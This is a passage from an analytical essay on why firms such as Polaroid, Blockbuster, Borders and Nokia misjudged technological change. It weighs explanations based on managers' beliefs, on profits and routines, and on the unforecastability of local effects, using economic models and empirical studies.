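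Kahneman and Lovallo also think that decision makers are too cautious because they judge each gamble separately. A manager who considers a single project with an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100 sees a 50 percent chance of a loss, but ten independent projects of this kind have only a 17 percent chance of losing money overall. A company that rejects them one at a time gives up a good portfolio. A film company could make this mistake with small digital projects. Polaroid fits this half of the theory less well, because spending $600 million on Helios was not cautious.

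The outside view only helps if the forecaster picks the right cases, and this is much harder for a technological change than for a curriculum. The past cases that the film makers cited were all encouraging. They pointed to 35-millimeter cameras, to paper in the computerized office, and to videotape, which according to William Fowble, Kodak's head of imaging, had also led people to predict the end of film. A set of companies that had lost their main product to a new technology would presumably have been less encouraging. In 1991 Booth had no agreed method for deciding which set Polaroid belonged to, and a person who already believes in prints will tend to think of the cases in which prints won.

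### From one manager to a whole company

Weinstein's students were judging their own lives, but a company's forecast passes through analysts, committees and budgets, and may change at each stage. Committees should cancel out some errors, but not those their members share. Suppose nine managers forecast next year's film sales. Each is typically off by 30 in a random direction, and all are also 20 too high because they share a belief. Averaging the nine forecasts reduces the random error to about 10, but the shared error remains 20. The committee's forecast is more accurate than most of its members', but it is still too high, and the managers' agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

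Much therefore depends on whether managers share their beliefs, and people who have worked together for a long time often do. When Polaroid went bankrupt, its average employee had been there for more than 20 years. Some people at Polaroid thought differently, but they weren't always welcome. Zelten, an engineer whom Polaroid had sponsored, recalls in his thesis, *Digital Photography and the Dynamics of Technology Innovation* (2002), that film paid for his digital projects and that others in the company often saw him and his colleagues as a sign of the threat to come. Yet even he concluded, a few months after the bankruptcy, that digital photography would not fully replace film. When his supervisor remarked that the draft read like a defender's perspective, he admitted that the criticism was perhaps deserved.

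Budgeting can also make a company's forecasts too optimistic. Suppose ten projects would each return 10 percent, and their sponsors' honest estimates range evenly from 1 to 19 percent. A committee that funds the three with the highest estimates will expect 17 percent and get 10, although the sponsors' estimates were unbiased on average. Managers who want funding also have a reason to exaggerate, and Lovallo and Kahneman blame organizational pressures as well as biases for over-optimistic investment forecasts. But a manager whose bonus depends on beating a sales target has a reason to forecast low. So the findings about individuals probably apply to companies where managers share a belief and nobody gains by challenging it, but a company's forecast can also be biased even if its people are unbiased.

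A company can also make the outside view compulsory, which few individuals manage to do for themselves. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, in which planners base their estimate on how comparable projects turned out. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use it alongside their traditional methods. The method suits bridges and railways, which have long records, but an instant-film company facing its first digital camera had far fewer comparable cases to draw on.

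### The objection that a belief can explain anything

Critics can object that a mistaken belief is too easy to find after a company has failed. If Polaroid had rushed a digital camera to market and lost heavily, a historian could have blamed a belief in technology for its own sake. If instant prints had survived, Polaroid's belief in hard copy would now look like admirable focus. Kodak is a real example of the problem. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, earlier accounts tended to portray the company as underestimating the change and underinvesting in digital technology, which is hard to reconcile with its early forecasts and research budget.

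Researchers can answer this by looking for the belief in documents from before the failure. For Polaroid, the flow chart, the seminar notes, the shareholders' sheet and Booth's interview all date from at least ten years before the bankruptcy. They are better evidence than the razor-and-blade quotations, which Davies does not date. Booth could have exaggerated his confidence to reassure investors when he spoke to Fortune, but the flow chart was not a press interview, and Polaroid spent hundreds of millions of dollars in line with what he said.

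*Analogical Reasoning, Cognition, and the Response to Technological Change (2020)* applies this approach to the Finnish phone maker Nokia. The researchers began collecting data in 2002, when Nokia was still the leading maker of handsets, and eventually gathered more than 18,000 pages of documents and 34 interviews. They searched for statements about the future that began with phrases such as "we believe" and "we foresee". Nokia had correctly forecast that phones would merge with the internet, music and games. Its managers had studied the personal computer industry, where Microsoft had risen while the hardware makers declined, and concluded that a phone maker would need its own distinctive operating system. This belief guided Nokia's investments for over a decade, leading it first to develop Symbian and later to choose Microsoft's Windows Phone over Google's Android, which the researchers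 think contributed to its decline. Nokia had followed the outside view in looking beyond its own industry, but it relied heavily on one analogy and became overconfident in it.

Evidence that managers already held a belief does not show that it caused what followed. At Polaroid, the belief and the profits both favored film. Film earned a gross profit of more than 60 percent, so even managers who saw the future perfectly might have put it first. Researchers have since measured managers' attention across many companies, which allows comparisons that a single case cannot. Nokia's new belief did not come from its existing profits. Its earlier phones had no operating system and had sold on design, brand and hardware, so its managers were acting against their own experience, which makes it more likely that the belief itself influenced their decisions. It is harder to say how much the belief harmed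 Nokia, because nobody knows how the company would have done if it had chosen Android.

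## The view that profits and routines hold the organization back

Economists usually start with profits when they explain cases like Polaroid's. They argue that leaders may know well what a technology will do to their organization and still respond late or badly, because the old business pays for wages and research and determines who gets promoted.

This explanation can be true even if experienced people saw what seems obvious now. Kodak's leaders, for instance, mostly expected digital photography to hurt the company. The explanation also implies that better information may not help much, whereas it should help if mistaken beliefs cause the trouble. Managers held back by profits and habits could know exactly what was coming and still do much the same.

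### What a monopolist gains from an invention

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its old product, and a new product that makes the old one worthless would earn 120. The monopolist would gain only 20 a year by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 120. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the newcomer will go ahead and the monopolist will not, even if they agree on every forecast. Economists call this the replacement effect and trace it to Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

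Arrow analyzed inventions that make an existing product cheaper, where the gap can be smaller. Suppose a product costs 10 to make and the number of units sold is 30 minus the price. A monopolist does best by charging 20, which sells 10 units and earns 100. If an invention cuts the cost to 8, the monopolist lowers its price to 19, sells 11 units and earns 121, so the invention is worth 21 to it. If many competing firms make the product instead, then before the invention they sell 20 units at a price of 10 and earn no profit. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of up to 2 on each unit, since they would go back to the old method if it were higher, and so collect 40. The monopolist gains less partly because it limits sales to keep its price high, so it saves money on fewer units.

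Arrow's result depends on a strong assumption, which he states explicitly, that only the monopolist can invent. He considered a firm closer to the competitive case if newcomers could challenge it with their own inventions. The replacement effect therefore applies to a company whose existing profits are safe unless it destroys them itself. Kodak was not in that position, because Sony and Canon could sell cameras whatever Kodak did.

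### When an incumbent has more to gain than a newcomer

In 1982, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped Arrow's assumption. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for the same patent, and whoever spends more gets it. Suppose the old product would keep some of its customers after a newcomer arrived.

| Who has the new product | Incumbent earns | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
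| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 120 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 30 | 40 |

The incumbent earns 120 if it wins the patent and 30 if it loses, so winning is worth 90 to it. The newcomer will pay at most 40. The incumbent can outbid the newcomer because one firm alone earns 120, while two firms competing on price earn 70 between them. The incumbent would even pay up to 70 for a patent it didn't plan to use, since its old monopoly earns 100 and competing with the newcomer earns 30.

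Richard Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, lists the conditions this argument needs. The biggest spender must be nearly certain to get the patent, the patent must shut out everyone else, and the newcomer must have no other way into the market. The newcomer must also be unable to strike a deal with the incumbent, a condition that Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed to be crucial. Suppose the newcomer wins and sells the patent to the incumbent for 65, halfway between 40 and 90. The incumbent ends up with 55 instead of 120, so losing the race costs it 65, exactly what the newcomer gains. The two firms therefore have equally strong motives to win, and the one that does research more cheaply should do so.

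Jennifer Reinganum, another economist, objected in 1983 that nobody can be sure of winning a research race by spending more. If a rival seems unlikely to succeed, the incumbent is in the position Arrow described and has little reason to hurry. A calculation much simpler than her model illustrates this. If no newcomer will arrive, the new product is worth 20 to the incumbent, and if one is certain to arrive, it is worth 90. At a 10 percent chance of arrival it is worth 27, and at 90 percent, 83. The incumbent values the product more than the newcomer does only if the chance is above about 29 percent.

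So the economic explanation also depends on the incumbent's forecast of its own future. An incumbent that holds back because it thinks its old profits are safe is mistaken if a rival is already on the way. Holding back can also be sensible if dozens of firms will enter whatever the incumbent does. Blocking one of them would not protect its old profits, so the best plan may be to collect those profits while they last.

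Arrow's result could even reverse when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper method, because the incumbent can keep selling the old product beside the new one. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* describes a model in which a monopolist earns more from the new product than a newcomer selling only that product, because the monopolist can use the two products to separate customers who will pay more from those who won't. *Product Innovation Incentives* reaches a similar result when the new product is the better of the two. Gilbert's reading of the empirical studies is more favorable to Arrow, because he finds little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some evidence that competition does.

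### Customers, pay and stock analysts

Arrow's monopolist considers all of its interests and makes one decision. In a real company, many people decide what to work on, and each sees only part of the business. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, based his explanation of why incumbents fail on this fact, first in a 1996 article with Joseph Bower about disk drive makers and then in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997).

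In the companies he studied, middle managers chose which projects to put in front of senior executives. They backed the projects that existing customers were asking for, since those were likely to sell and to help the managers' careers. A product that had a small market and low margins, and that the best customers didn't want, gradually lost its engineers, even after executives had formally approved it.

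Seagate, a leading maker of disk drives for desktop computers, had working prototypes of a smaller drive in 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to the computer makers that bought its existing drives. These customers wanted more storage rather than a smaller box, so Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company started by people from Seagate and one of its rivals, sold small drives to makers of portable computers. Within a few years the small drives could hold enough for desktop computers too, and Seagate had to catch up.

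Christensen thought that Seagate's executives had read their own customers accurately, but that does less to show that they knew what was coming. A manager who expected small drives to take over desktop computers within three years would have had a strong commercial reason to keep the project alive. Seagate's budgeting process seems to have let everyone avoid forecasting how small drives would affect the company, rather than overruling someone who had made that forecast.

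Pay can have the same effect as budgets. *Inertia and Incentives* (Henderson and Kaplan, 2005) describes how Andersen Consulting, a firm that installed computer systems, hired experienced strategy consultants in the late 1980s. The recruits expected large individual bonuses, but Andersen's existing consultants had never received bonuses and had come to trust that everyone would eventually get what they deserved. To preserve that trust, the firm offered the recruits something close to its old pay system, and many of them left. Andersen's leaders had decided to enter the strategy business and knew roughly what strategy consultants earned elsewhere, but their existing staff would have seen the new pay as a broken promise.

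Henderson and Kaplan use the case to argue against separating interests from beliefs. In their view, a company's routines include a shared belief, formed over years, about what deserves a reward. They also point out that economists had no theory of why pay systems should be hard to change. If they are right, historians will seldom find a case that interests or beliefs alone explain, and the useful question is what the people in charge would have done with a better forecast.

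Shareholders can also hold a company back, even if everyone inside it agrees. In a 2010 article in *Organization Science*, the management scholar Mary Benner examined what securities analysts wrote about photography companies facing digital cameras and telephone companies facing internet calls. She found that analysts paid more attention to, and were more positive about, strategies that extended the old technology than strategies that responded directly to the new one. The analyst who complained in 1992 about Kodak's ten-year panic fits her finding.

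Analysts may have had good reasons, though. Kodak's digital ventures were losing money, and an analyst who advises clients for the next year or two need not care who will own the market in fifteen years. Benner's evidence also concerns what analysts wrote, and it is much harder to show that a company changed its plans as a result. At the video rental chain Blockbuster, a shareholder went further and took seats on the board.

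### Blockbuster's online service

Blockbuster rented out films from thousands of stores, while its main online rival, Netflix, mailed DVDs to subscribers. In late 2006 Blockbuster's chief executive, John Antioco, launched a competing service called Total Access. Subscribers ordered films online and could return them by mail or exchange them at a store for another film, free of charge. Netflix had no stores and could not match this. But some of the people who picked up a free film would otherwise have paid to rent one, so the service took rental income from Blockbuster's own stores.

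Antioco accepted that. GlobeSt's *Blockbuster Could Reduce Store Size* (February 2007) reported that the service already had more than two million subscribers and that the company wanted three million by the end of March. Antioco said the chain might shrink its stores to around 3,000 square feet, and that he wanted it to be a "bricks, clicks and flicks" retailer by the start of 2008.

By then he was working with a divided board. The investor Carl Icahn had bought nearly 10 percent of the company, and in May 2005 shareholders elected him and two allies to its seven-member board. Antioco lost his own seat in that vote, and the directors had to reappoint him. O'Keefe's report on the vote quotes Antioco as saying he still believed in his strategy. Antioco stayed for two more years, long enough to launch Total Access, although Fortune's *Icahn vs Netflix* (2012) describes Icahn winning the fight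 and pushing him out as one event. He agreed to leave in 2007 with a payment of about $8 million, as Next TV's *Blockbuster Finish for Antioco* reported at the time.

His successor, James Keyes, reversed the policy within months. In its results for the third quarter of 2007, Blockbuster (2007) announced that it had changed the prices of Total Access, cut its advertising and kept in-store promotion to a minimum. It presented the resulting loss of subscribers as a success because the ones who left had been unprofitable. The change did succeed by the company's own measure. Chain Store Age's *Blockbuster Profit Quadruples* (2008) gives a net income of $38.1 million for the last quarter of 2007, up from $8.3 million a year earlier. Keyes credited cost cuts, the new subscription terms and a renewed focus on the stores.

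Total Access had 3.1 million customers at the end of the year, the same as in September, while Netflix added 451,000 in those three months and reached 7.5 million, according to a news story copied on a blog, *Blockbuster finish for movie rental co* (2008). In the same story, Keyes said that Blockbuster's stores were "underutilized" and that keeping new releases on the shelves would bring in more rentals. He also wanted to try making weak stores profitable before closing any, according to GlobeSt's *Blockbuster Tests Store Renovations* (2008). Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in September 2010.

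Blockbuster's documents support the profit explanation better than Polaroid's do. Its online service was growing fast and losing money. Antioco wanted to keep funding it, but after a shareholder revolt led by Icahn, the new chief executive, Keyes, stopped. An executive whose job depended on the next quarterly result would have done the same. Still, Icahn and Keyes may simply have disagreed with Antioco's forecast of how long people would go on visiting video stores.

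Antioco's own account is less useful, because he wrote it after the bankruptcy. Korn Ferry's *How Blockbuster Became 'House of Cards'* quotes his 2011 claim that the online service would have had 10 million subscribers if the company had kept going. Gruenwedel's *Icahn, Antioco Opine on Blockbuster Fall* (2011) calls the essays that Antioco and Icahn published that year "self-serving". Antioco's trades in Netflix shares are better evidence of what he believed. According to VideoNuze's *Former Blockbuster CEO and Investor Square Off Over Company's Failure*, he bought shares at about $20 after he left Blockbuster and sold them at $35, so even he did not foresee how large Netflix would become.

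The best-known Blockbuster story, that the company turned down a chance to buy Netflix for $50 million, doesn't settle the question either. It relies on the memory of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Antioco denies it in Frankel's *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff*.

Blockbuster barely meets the three-part test. In its results for the first quarter of 2008, Blockbuster (2008) described Total Access as "positioned for growth", which was right about online subscriptions in general. In the same release, Keyes praised the "underlying strength" of the core rental business, a local forecast that proved wrong when the company went bankrupt two years later. He seems to have misjudged both how quickly the stores would lose customers and to whom. In December 2008, he told the Motley Fool, an investment website, that he saw Wal-Mart and Apple, not Netflix, as his competition.

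The test doesn't require Netflix to have caused the bankruptcy, and Keyes insists that it did not, according to the headline of Fortune's *Blockbuster's ex-CEO, still plagued as 'the guy that failed to keep up'* (2024). Blockbuster had borrowed heavily to pay its shareholders a special dividend when it separated from its parent company, Viacom, in 2004, and it carried much of that debt into the financial crisis. The debt would also help to explain the reversal, because a heavily indebted company can afford fewer years of losses on a new service, however good its forecast.

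### Borders and Amazon

The bookseller Borders opened its own website in 1998 and lost money on it. In April 2001 it announced that Amazon would run the site instead. Amazon supplied the books, set the prices, shipped the orders, dealt with the customers and paid Borders a fee on each sale. The toy chain Toys "R" Us had made a similar arrangement the year before. Borders ended its arrangement with Amazon in 2008 and reopened its own site, about six months after Amazon had introduced the Kindle e-reader. It went bankrupt in February 2011 and closed its last stores that year.

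Borders more likely made the deal to avoid the expense of catching up with Amazon than to protect its stores from cannibalization by the internet, the reason people often give. Staying offline could not keep its customers away from Amazon, and the deal sent them there. Catching up would have been very expensive. Its larger rival Barnes & Noble kept its own website and lost money on it for years. On the 2001 figures alone, renting out the site was a reasonable way to stop a loss, but it hurt Borders later. By 2008 Amazon had spent seven years learning what Borders' online customers liked to read, and Borders had little experience of selling to them.

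Borders does not clearly pass the three-part test. Its announcement is a dated plan and the outcome is known, but it may not meet the first condition. Borders may have handed over its website because it expected online bookselling to grow and thought it could not compete, or because it expected online bookselling to stay small. In the first case, it may have judged its own chances online correctly but underestimated what losing those customers would do to its stores, which would be a local misjudgment. In the second, it was wrong about the trend. Someone with access to the board papers from early 2001 could probably tell which.

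### Newspapers

Some newspaper people saw the change coming early. In August 1992, when the World Wide Web had a few dozen sites at most, Robert Kaiser, the managing editor of The Washington Post, wrote a memo to his colleagues after a conference in Japan. He warned that electronic media might eventually swallow the Post or make it an anachronism, and he urged the paper to start work on electronic classified advertising.

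Cozzolino and Verona (2022), in *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, studied six Italian newspapers from 1995 to 2019. They point out that the internet devalued the newspapers' complementary assets, which were the presses, the delivery networks and the staff who sold advertisements, while reporters' and editors' skills kept their value. The complementary assets had been costly and hard to copy, and a newspaper needed them to sell stories to readers and readers' attention to advertisers. Online, anyone could reach both groups cheaply. In the United States in 2011, newspapers lost ten dollars in print for every dollar they gained from digital business, according to a Pew Research Center figure that Cozzolino and Verona cite.

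In the most influential study of how newspapers responded, published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2005, Clark Gilbert (not the economist Richard Gilbert) compared how eight newspapers had moved online. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organization spends money on, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses the money. He found that a perceived threat can reduce the first while increasing the second. When managers saw the internet as a threat to the newspaper, they found money for it quickly, even though it earned little. But people who feel threatened also tend to tighten control and rely on what they know. Senior newspaper managers took charge of the websites, allowed few experiments, and produced sites that largely copied the printed paper.

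The replacement effect alone does not easily explain how newspapers responded. Many American newspapers had been close to monopolies in their own cities, so Arrow's argument implies that their digital budgets should have been small. The budgets grew once managers thought that someone else would take the business, which fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument. The newspapers then spent the money through routines they had not changed. Like Polaroid, they spent generously on a digital version of their old product.

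Clark Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit, where people could treat the internet as an opportunity without having to defend the newspaper. The parent company would still feel threatened enough to pay for it.

Eight newspapers are a small sample, and a later study only partly supports the finding. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his colleagues repeated the analysis with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. According to a summary from ESCP business school, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, fear of a loss led managers to free up money, but only when they felt moderately in control of the situation. Managers who expected a gain also freed up money if they felt in control, although by Clark Gilbert's account only a threat should have had that effect. The researchers agreed with Gilbert that a separate unit encourages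 people to experiment.

Cozzolino and Verona found that Italian newspapers that experimented with their customers were more likely to change their minds about what readers valued, and those that experimented with competitors and other online companies were more likely to change their minds about how to earn money. So a routine that discourages experiments can also preserve a mistaken belief, much as Henderson and Kaplan would expect.

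The three-part test applies to one organization at a time, so the newspaper industry as a whole can't pass or fail it. Managers who called the internet a threat had the direction right. Those who then put a copy of the printed paper online were implicitly forecasting that readers and advertisers would keep paying for the same bundle of news and ads for jobs, houses and used cars. They were wrong. Much of the advertising went to websites that carried no news, which is a channel error. A newspaper with a dated plan of this kind would meet the test.

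Kaiser's memo is not an example of misjudgment, because he was right about both the trend and the Post. The company also adopted something like his idea about classified advertising, joining other newspaper publishers in a separate business that built the car sales website Cars.com. In 2013 it sold the newspaper to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, for $250 million. The following year it sold its share of the classified business, about a sixth, for more than $400 million.

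## The view that the local effect could not have been known

Some scholars think a well-informed person could often see that a technology would spread, but nobody could see what it would do to one particular company, because that depended on future products, rivals and prices. Probably nobody at The Washington Post, for example, could have worked out in 1992 that a one-sixth share of a classified advertising business would one day sell for more than the newspaper. People who blame managers' beliefs, or profits and routines, tend to assume that a better local forecast was possible. If it wasn't, many local misjudgments are more like bad luck than mistakes.

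### What a local forecaster has to know

Suppose the managers of the invented film firm know for certain that the digital market will reach 150. They think their share could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent and their margin anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. Their profit could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 36, a 24-fold range despite a perfect forecast of the trend. Even 36 is less than the 42 that film earned, so they can still be sure that profit will fall. On these numbers, the view is a much better excuse for misjudging the size of the effect than for misjudging its direction.

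Fixed costs also make the direction of the effect uncertain. A bookselling chain with sales of 100 might pay 60 for books and other things that shrink with sales, and 35 for rent and staff that do not, which leaves a profit of 5. If it loses 10 percent of its sales to the internet, it still earns 1, but if it loses 15 percent, it makes a loss. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (King and Baatartogtokh, 2015) quotes a professor who described Borders similarly, saying that the chain "needed all of their customers" and could not cover its fixed costs once Amazon began to take some of them.

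Rivals are even harder to foresee. King and Baatartogtokh think that in at least 30 percent of the cases they studied, new infrastructure or a changing population set off a "gold rush" in which incumbents and newcomers all searched for the best business model. If five incumbents and 95 newcomers join in, each with the same chance of finding it, a newcomer will win 95 times in 100 even if no incumbent has misjudged anything. An incumbent could not have known which newcomer would beat it. But it could perhaps have known that its own chance was only about 1 percent, in which case a company that bet everything on winning would have misjudged its position.

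### How fast a new technology replaces an old one

Dates are the part of the problem for which researchers have the best theory. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, start from the fact that customers care about how well a technology works in use, and that this depends on other products. An electric car with an excellent battery is of little use to a driver who has nowhere to charge it. (Kapoor also co-wrote the research on Kodak, so the two bodies of work are not independent.)

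Adner and Kapoor therefore look at how many obstacles the new technology still faces, mainly other products that its users need and cannot yet buy. They also look at how much room the old technology has to improve, through its own design, its parts or the products people use with it. Gasoline cars, for instance, gained from better engines and cleaner fuels while electric cars still lacked charging stations. Combining these two factors gives four patterns.

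| Pattern | Obstacles facing the new technology | Room left in the old one | Expected replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | Few | Little | Fast | Inkjet printers and dot-matrix printers |
| Robust coexistence | Few | Much | Gradual | Hybrid cars and gasoline cars |
| Illusion of resilience | Many | Little | Almost none, then fast | High-definition and ordinary television |
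| Robust resilience | Many | Much | Slowest | Radio tags and bar codes |

The Mack Institute's *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives printers and bar codes as examples. Bar codes show how an old technology can become more useful without changing much itself. In the 1980s shops used them to read prices into cash registers, in the 1990s to estimate stock from daily or weekly sales, and later to manage stock and reorder goods in real time. Better computers around the bar code made these uses possible.

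The most dangerous pattern for an incumbent is the illusion of resilience, in which the old technology keeps nearly the whole market only because the new one still lacks something it needs. Once that arrives, customers switch quickly. *Right Tech, Wrong Time* (Adner and Kapoor, Harvard Business Review, 2016) describes how high-definition television waited about 30 years for suitable cameras, broadcast standards and production methods. For most of that time, a maker of ordinary televisions could have looked at its sales and seen no threat.

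The one warning sign Adner and Kapoor expect is that the old technology holds its share while its market stops growing. But film sales grew through the 1990s, so a manager watching for this sign would have felt reassured just before sales collapsed.

### The evidence from chip-making

Adner and Kapoor tested these ideas on semiconductor lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon wafers. A machine sends light or another kind of energy through a mask, a sort of stencil of the circuit, onto a wafer with a sensitive coating called a resist. The smallest feature it can print is

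k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a number that depends on the mask and the resist. The machine's maker controls λ and NA, and other companies supply the mask and resist.

The formula shows how an old generation can survive. Moving from 193-nanometer to 157-nanometer light makes features 19 percent smaller if nothing else changes. But the owner of a 193-nanometer machine gets the same gain from masks and resists that cut k₁ by 19 percent, without buying a new machine, which can cost over $20 million.

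Between 1972 and 2009, new generations of machines competed with the dominant generation ten times. Each time, the new machines could print smaller features from the day they went on sale, and customers wanted smaller features and knew the machines existed. Adner and Kapoor measured how long each new generation took to overtake the old one in annual market share. They used sales data, trade journals and interviews with 32 industry experts to rate the obstacles and the room for improvement as high or low.

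Three generations took off almost at once, including one that kept the 193-nanometer light but changed its path to the wafer. Three others took much longer, and another three, which used electron beams, X-rays and 157-nanometer light, never took off despite years of work. Every new machine was better than the old one, so quality cannot explain the difference in pace. Adner and Kapoor report strong support for their four patterns.

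The industry's own forecasts were often wrong. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click*, Kapoor says published industry roadmaps forecast that new technologies would reach the mainstream in three to five years, but more often than not they took twice as long, and many never arrived. Companies and governments were often spending hundreds of millions of dollars based on these forecasts.

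Christensen, whose theory of why incumbents fail is the best known, also misjudged some cases. In 1995 he and Bower suggested that new competitors would displace disk drive makers who stuck with 2.5-inch drives and ignored 1.8-inch ones. Gary Marks, a vice president at Conner Peripherals, disagreed publicly, and they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". King and Baatartogtokh report that the 2.5-inch drives won and that nobody makes the smaller ones now. Conner had beaten Seagate with a smaller drive, so Marks knew how such a change could happen, and he correctly judged that this one would not.

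These were mostly errors about the trend. They suggest that trends are harder to forecast than people usually assume when they say that only the local effect was hard to foresee. Some companies remembered for being right about a trend may have been lucky.

Adner and Kapoor's evidence is also limited because they rated the obstacles after the contests were over, when everyone knew which machines had succeeded. Explaining ten past contests is easier than predicting the next one. Even afterwards, experts disagree about the causes. In a 1995 study, Rebecca Henderson attributed the failure of X-ray lithography to improvements in the older optical machines, while Adner and Kapoor attributed much of it to obstacles that X-ray machines faced themselves. Adner and Kapoor also chose an industry in which customers and skills changed little, so their results are about how fast a market switches, not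 which company will profit when it does.

### Whether the famous failures are a fair sample

Sceptics go further and doubt that there is any pattern to explain. They point out that famous cases became famous because they ended badly. The historian Jill Lepore made this complaint about Christensen in The New Yorker in 2014, calling his first book "a set of handpicked case studies" (quoted in e-Literate).

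Studying only failures can make good forecasters look biased. Suppose 100 companies each forecast a 20 percent fall in profit. Ten lose all their profit, 80 lose 12.5 percent and ten lose nothing. The average fall is 20 percent, as forecast. But a historian who studies only the ten that lost all their profit will find that each underestimated the damage by 80 percentage points, and will probably look for a shared flaw in their thinking. All ten cases would meet the three-part test for a local misjudgment if the companies had written their forecasts down. The test can therefore show that a forecast was wrong, but not that anyone could have made a better one.

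The next premise, that people forget the companies that foresaw a change and coped, is largely true. King and Baatartogtokh mention Disney, which had a studio built on hand drawing when computer animation arrived. It worked with the newcomer Pixar and later bought it, recognizing that its strengths lay in marketing, distribution and theme parks. Few people describe this as a case of forecasting. Birkinshaw avoided the problem by following 58 companies that led six industries in 1990 through to 2020, and most of them survived. Estimating how common local misjudgment is requires a sample like his.

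But forgotten successes matter less for explaining a single case. Disney's good judgment is no evidence that Polaroid's managers were right to expect people to keep wanting prints.

Sceptics also doubt many of the quotations and anecdotes, with good reason in cases such as Olsen's remark about home computers and the disputed offer to sell Netflix to Blockbuster. Even careful authors repeat such legends. *Right Tech, Wrong Time* says that Blockbuster failed because it "ignored the shift from video rentals to streaming", which leaves out that the company built an online rental service with three million customers and then stopped promoting it. But the weakest stories tend to be about companies that missed the trend altogether, and doubts about them do not affect cases that are based on dated documents, such as Polaroid's and Nokia's.

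The sceptics are right that famous failures cannot show how often companies misjudge themselves, or whether their forecasts are biased in one direction on average, but this does not mean that no company misjudged anything.

### Re-examining Christensen's cases

King and Baatartogtokh tested how well Christensen's examples fit his theory. They looked for people who knew each of the 77 cases in his first two books on the subject well. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, says they interviewed 82 experts, of whom 58 percent were academics, 18 percent other writers of book-length histories, 10 percent financial analysts and 14 percent people from the industries. The interviewers promised anonymity and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end.

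The interviewers asked about three conditions in the theory: that leading companies had been steadily improving their products, that the improvements had gone beyond what most customers could use, and that the leaders had been able to respond to the newcomer. They also asked about the theory's predicted result, that the leaders "floundered", which they explained as losing significant market share.

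| Part of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Leaders were improving their products | 53 |
| Improvements went beyond customers' needs | 17 |
| Leaders were able to respond | 47 |
| Leaders floundered | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Christensen had chosen the cases himself, which should have favored his theory. The coding favored it too, because the researchers counted the answer that supported the theory when experts on a case disagreed, according to the notes to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review.

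The seven cases matter less than the rows above them for judging what managers could have known. No more than 17 cases could have met all four parts, because so few experts thought that products had outrun customers' needs. If the four parts were unrelated, about four or five cases would have met them all by chance, slightly fewer than the seven found. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) describes the researchers' reading of the theory as "very literal", and more cases would have met a looser reading. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere and the lawyer Martin Bienenstock disputed the conclusions in the same journal the following spring (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016).

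The 30 cases in which leaders could not respond better support the view that managers were not at fault. Regulation prevented American airlines from competing on price before 1978. Christensen suggested that post offices should have offered email, but an expert pointed out that their executives had little control even over prices and working practices. Bethlehem Steel was paying for the pensions and health care of a growing number of retirees from the earnings of a shrinking number of active workers. Asked whether he could have saved it, Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, said, "I don't think Christ could have done it." Managers in this position may have forecast the outcome correctly but had no way to change it.

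Christensen chose his examples to show incumbents losing, yet in 29 of them, more than a third, the incumbents kept their place. Some new technologies helped the old business, as credit scoring helped banks that lent to small companies. Others reached different customers. If an expert on incumbents could misread these outcomes even after the fact, a manager could easily misread them in advance.

However, King and Baatartogtokh asked what companies did, what they could do and what happened to them, but not what managers had forecast, so their survey cannot show that the outcomes were unforeseeable. Experts who know that a company lost may also be too ready to say that it never had a chance.

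Some experts did volunteer examples of managers who misread a threat. High-end bookshops at first dismissed the chain stores in shopping malls. Makers of conventionally printed books and papers doubted that digital printing would ever be fast or good enough. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef, partly because their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed, and later regretted doing so. King and Baatartogtokh accept the theory as a useful warning about short-sighted managers but deny that it predicts what most companies will do.

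### What uncertainty does not excuse

A company that doesn't know when a change will come has reason to plan for several dates, but companies often plan for only one. Kodak, for example, planned to break even on digital photography in 1997.

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, show how a company could estimate a range for when a new technology will catch up with an old one. They argue that technologies improve at fairly steady rates, from about 3 to 65 percent a year, and that people start adopting a new technology in earnest when it performs roughly as well as the old one. Suppose a new technology performs a hundredth as well per dollar as the old one, which improves by 5 percent a year. The new one will catch up in 13 years if it improves by 50 percent a year, in 16 years at 40 percent, and in 22 years at 30 percent.

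A company that knew this could not predict the year customers would arrive, but it could estimate the cost of guessing wrong. Suppose a full-scale business in the new technology costs 100 a year until customers arrive, and a small team costs 10. If the company goes to full scale in year 13 and customers arrive in year 22, it will have spent 900. With a small team it would have spent 90, but it might lose a year or two of sales while it expanded. The better choice depends on how much a company gains by being first into the market. Kapoor says he found that first movers did worse where a new technology still faced serious obstacles.

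Benson and Magee tested their method on the internet's replacement of mailed music discs and mailed films, and found that it worked reasonably well. However, they chose two cases where the new technology had already replaced the old one, and the method estimates only the date. A DVD rental company using it would have learned roughly when films would start to move online, but nothing about its own share or margin.

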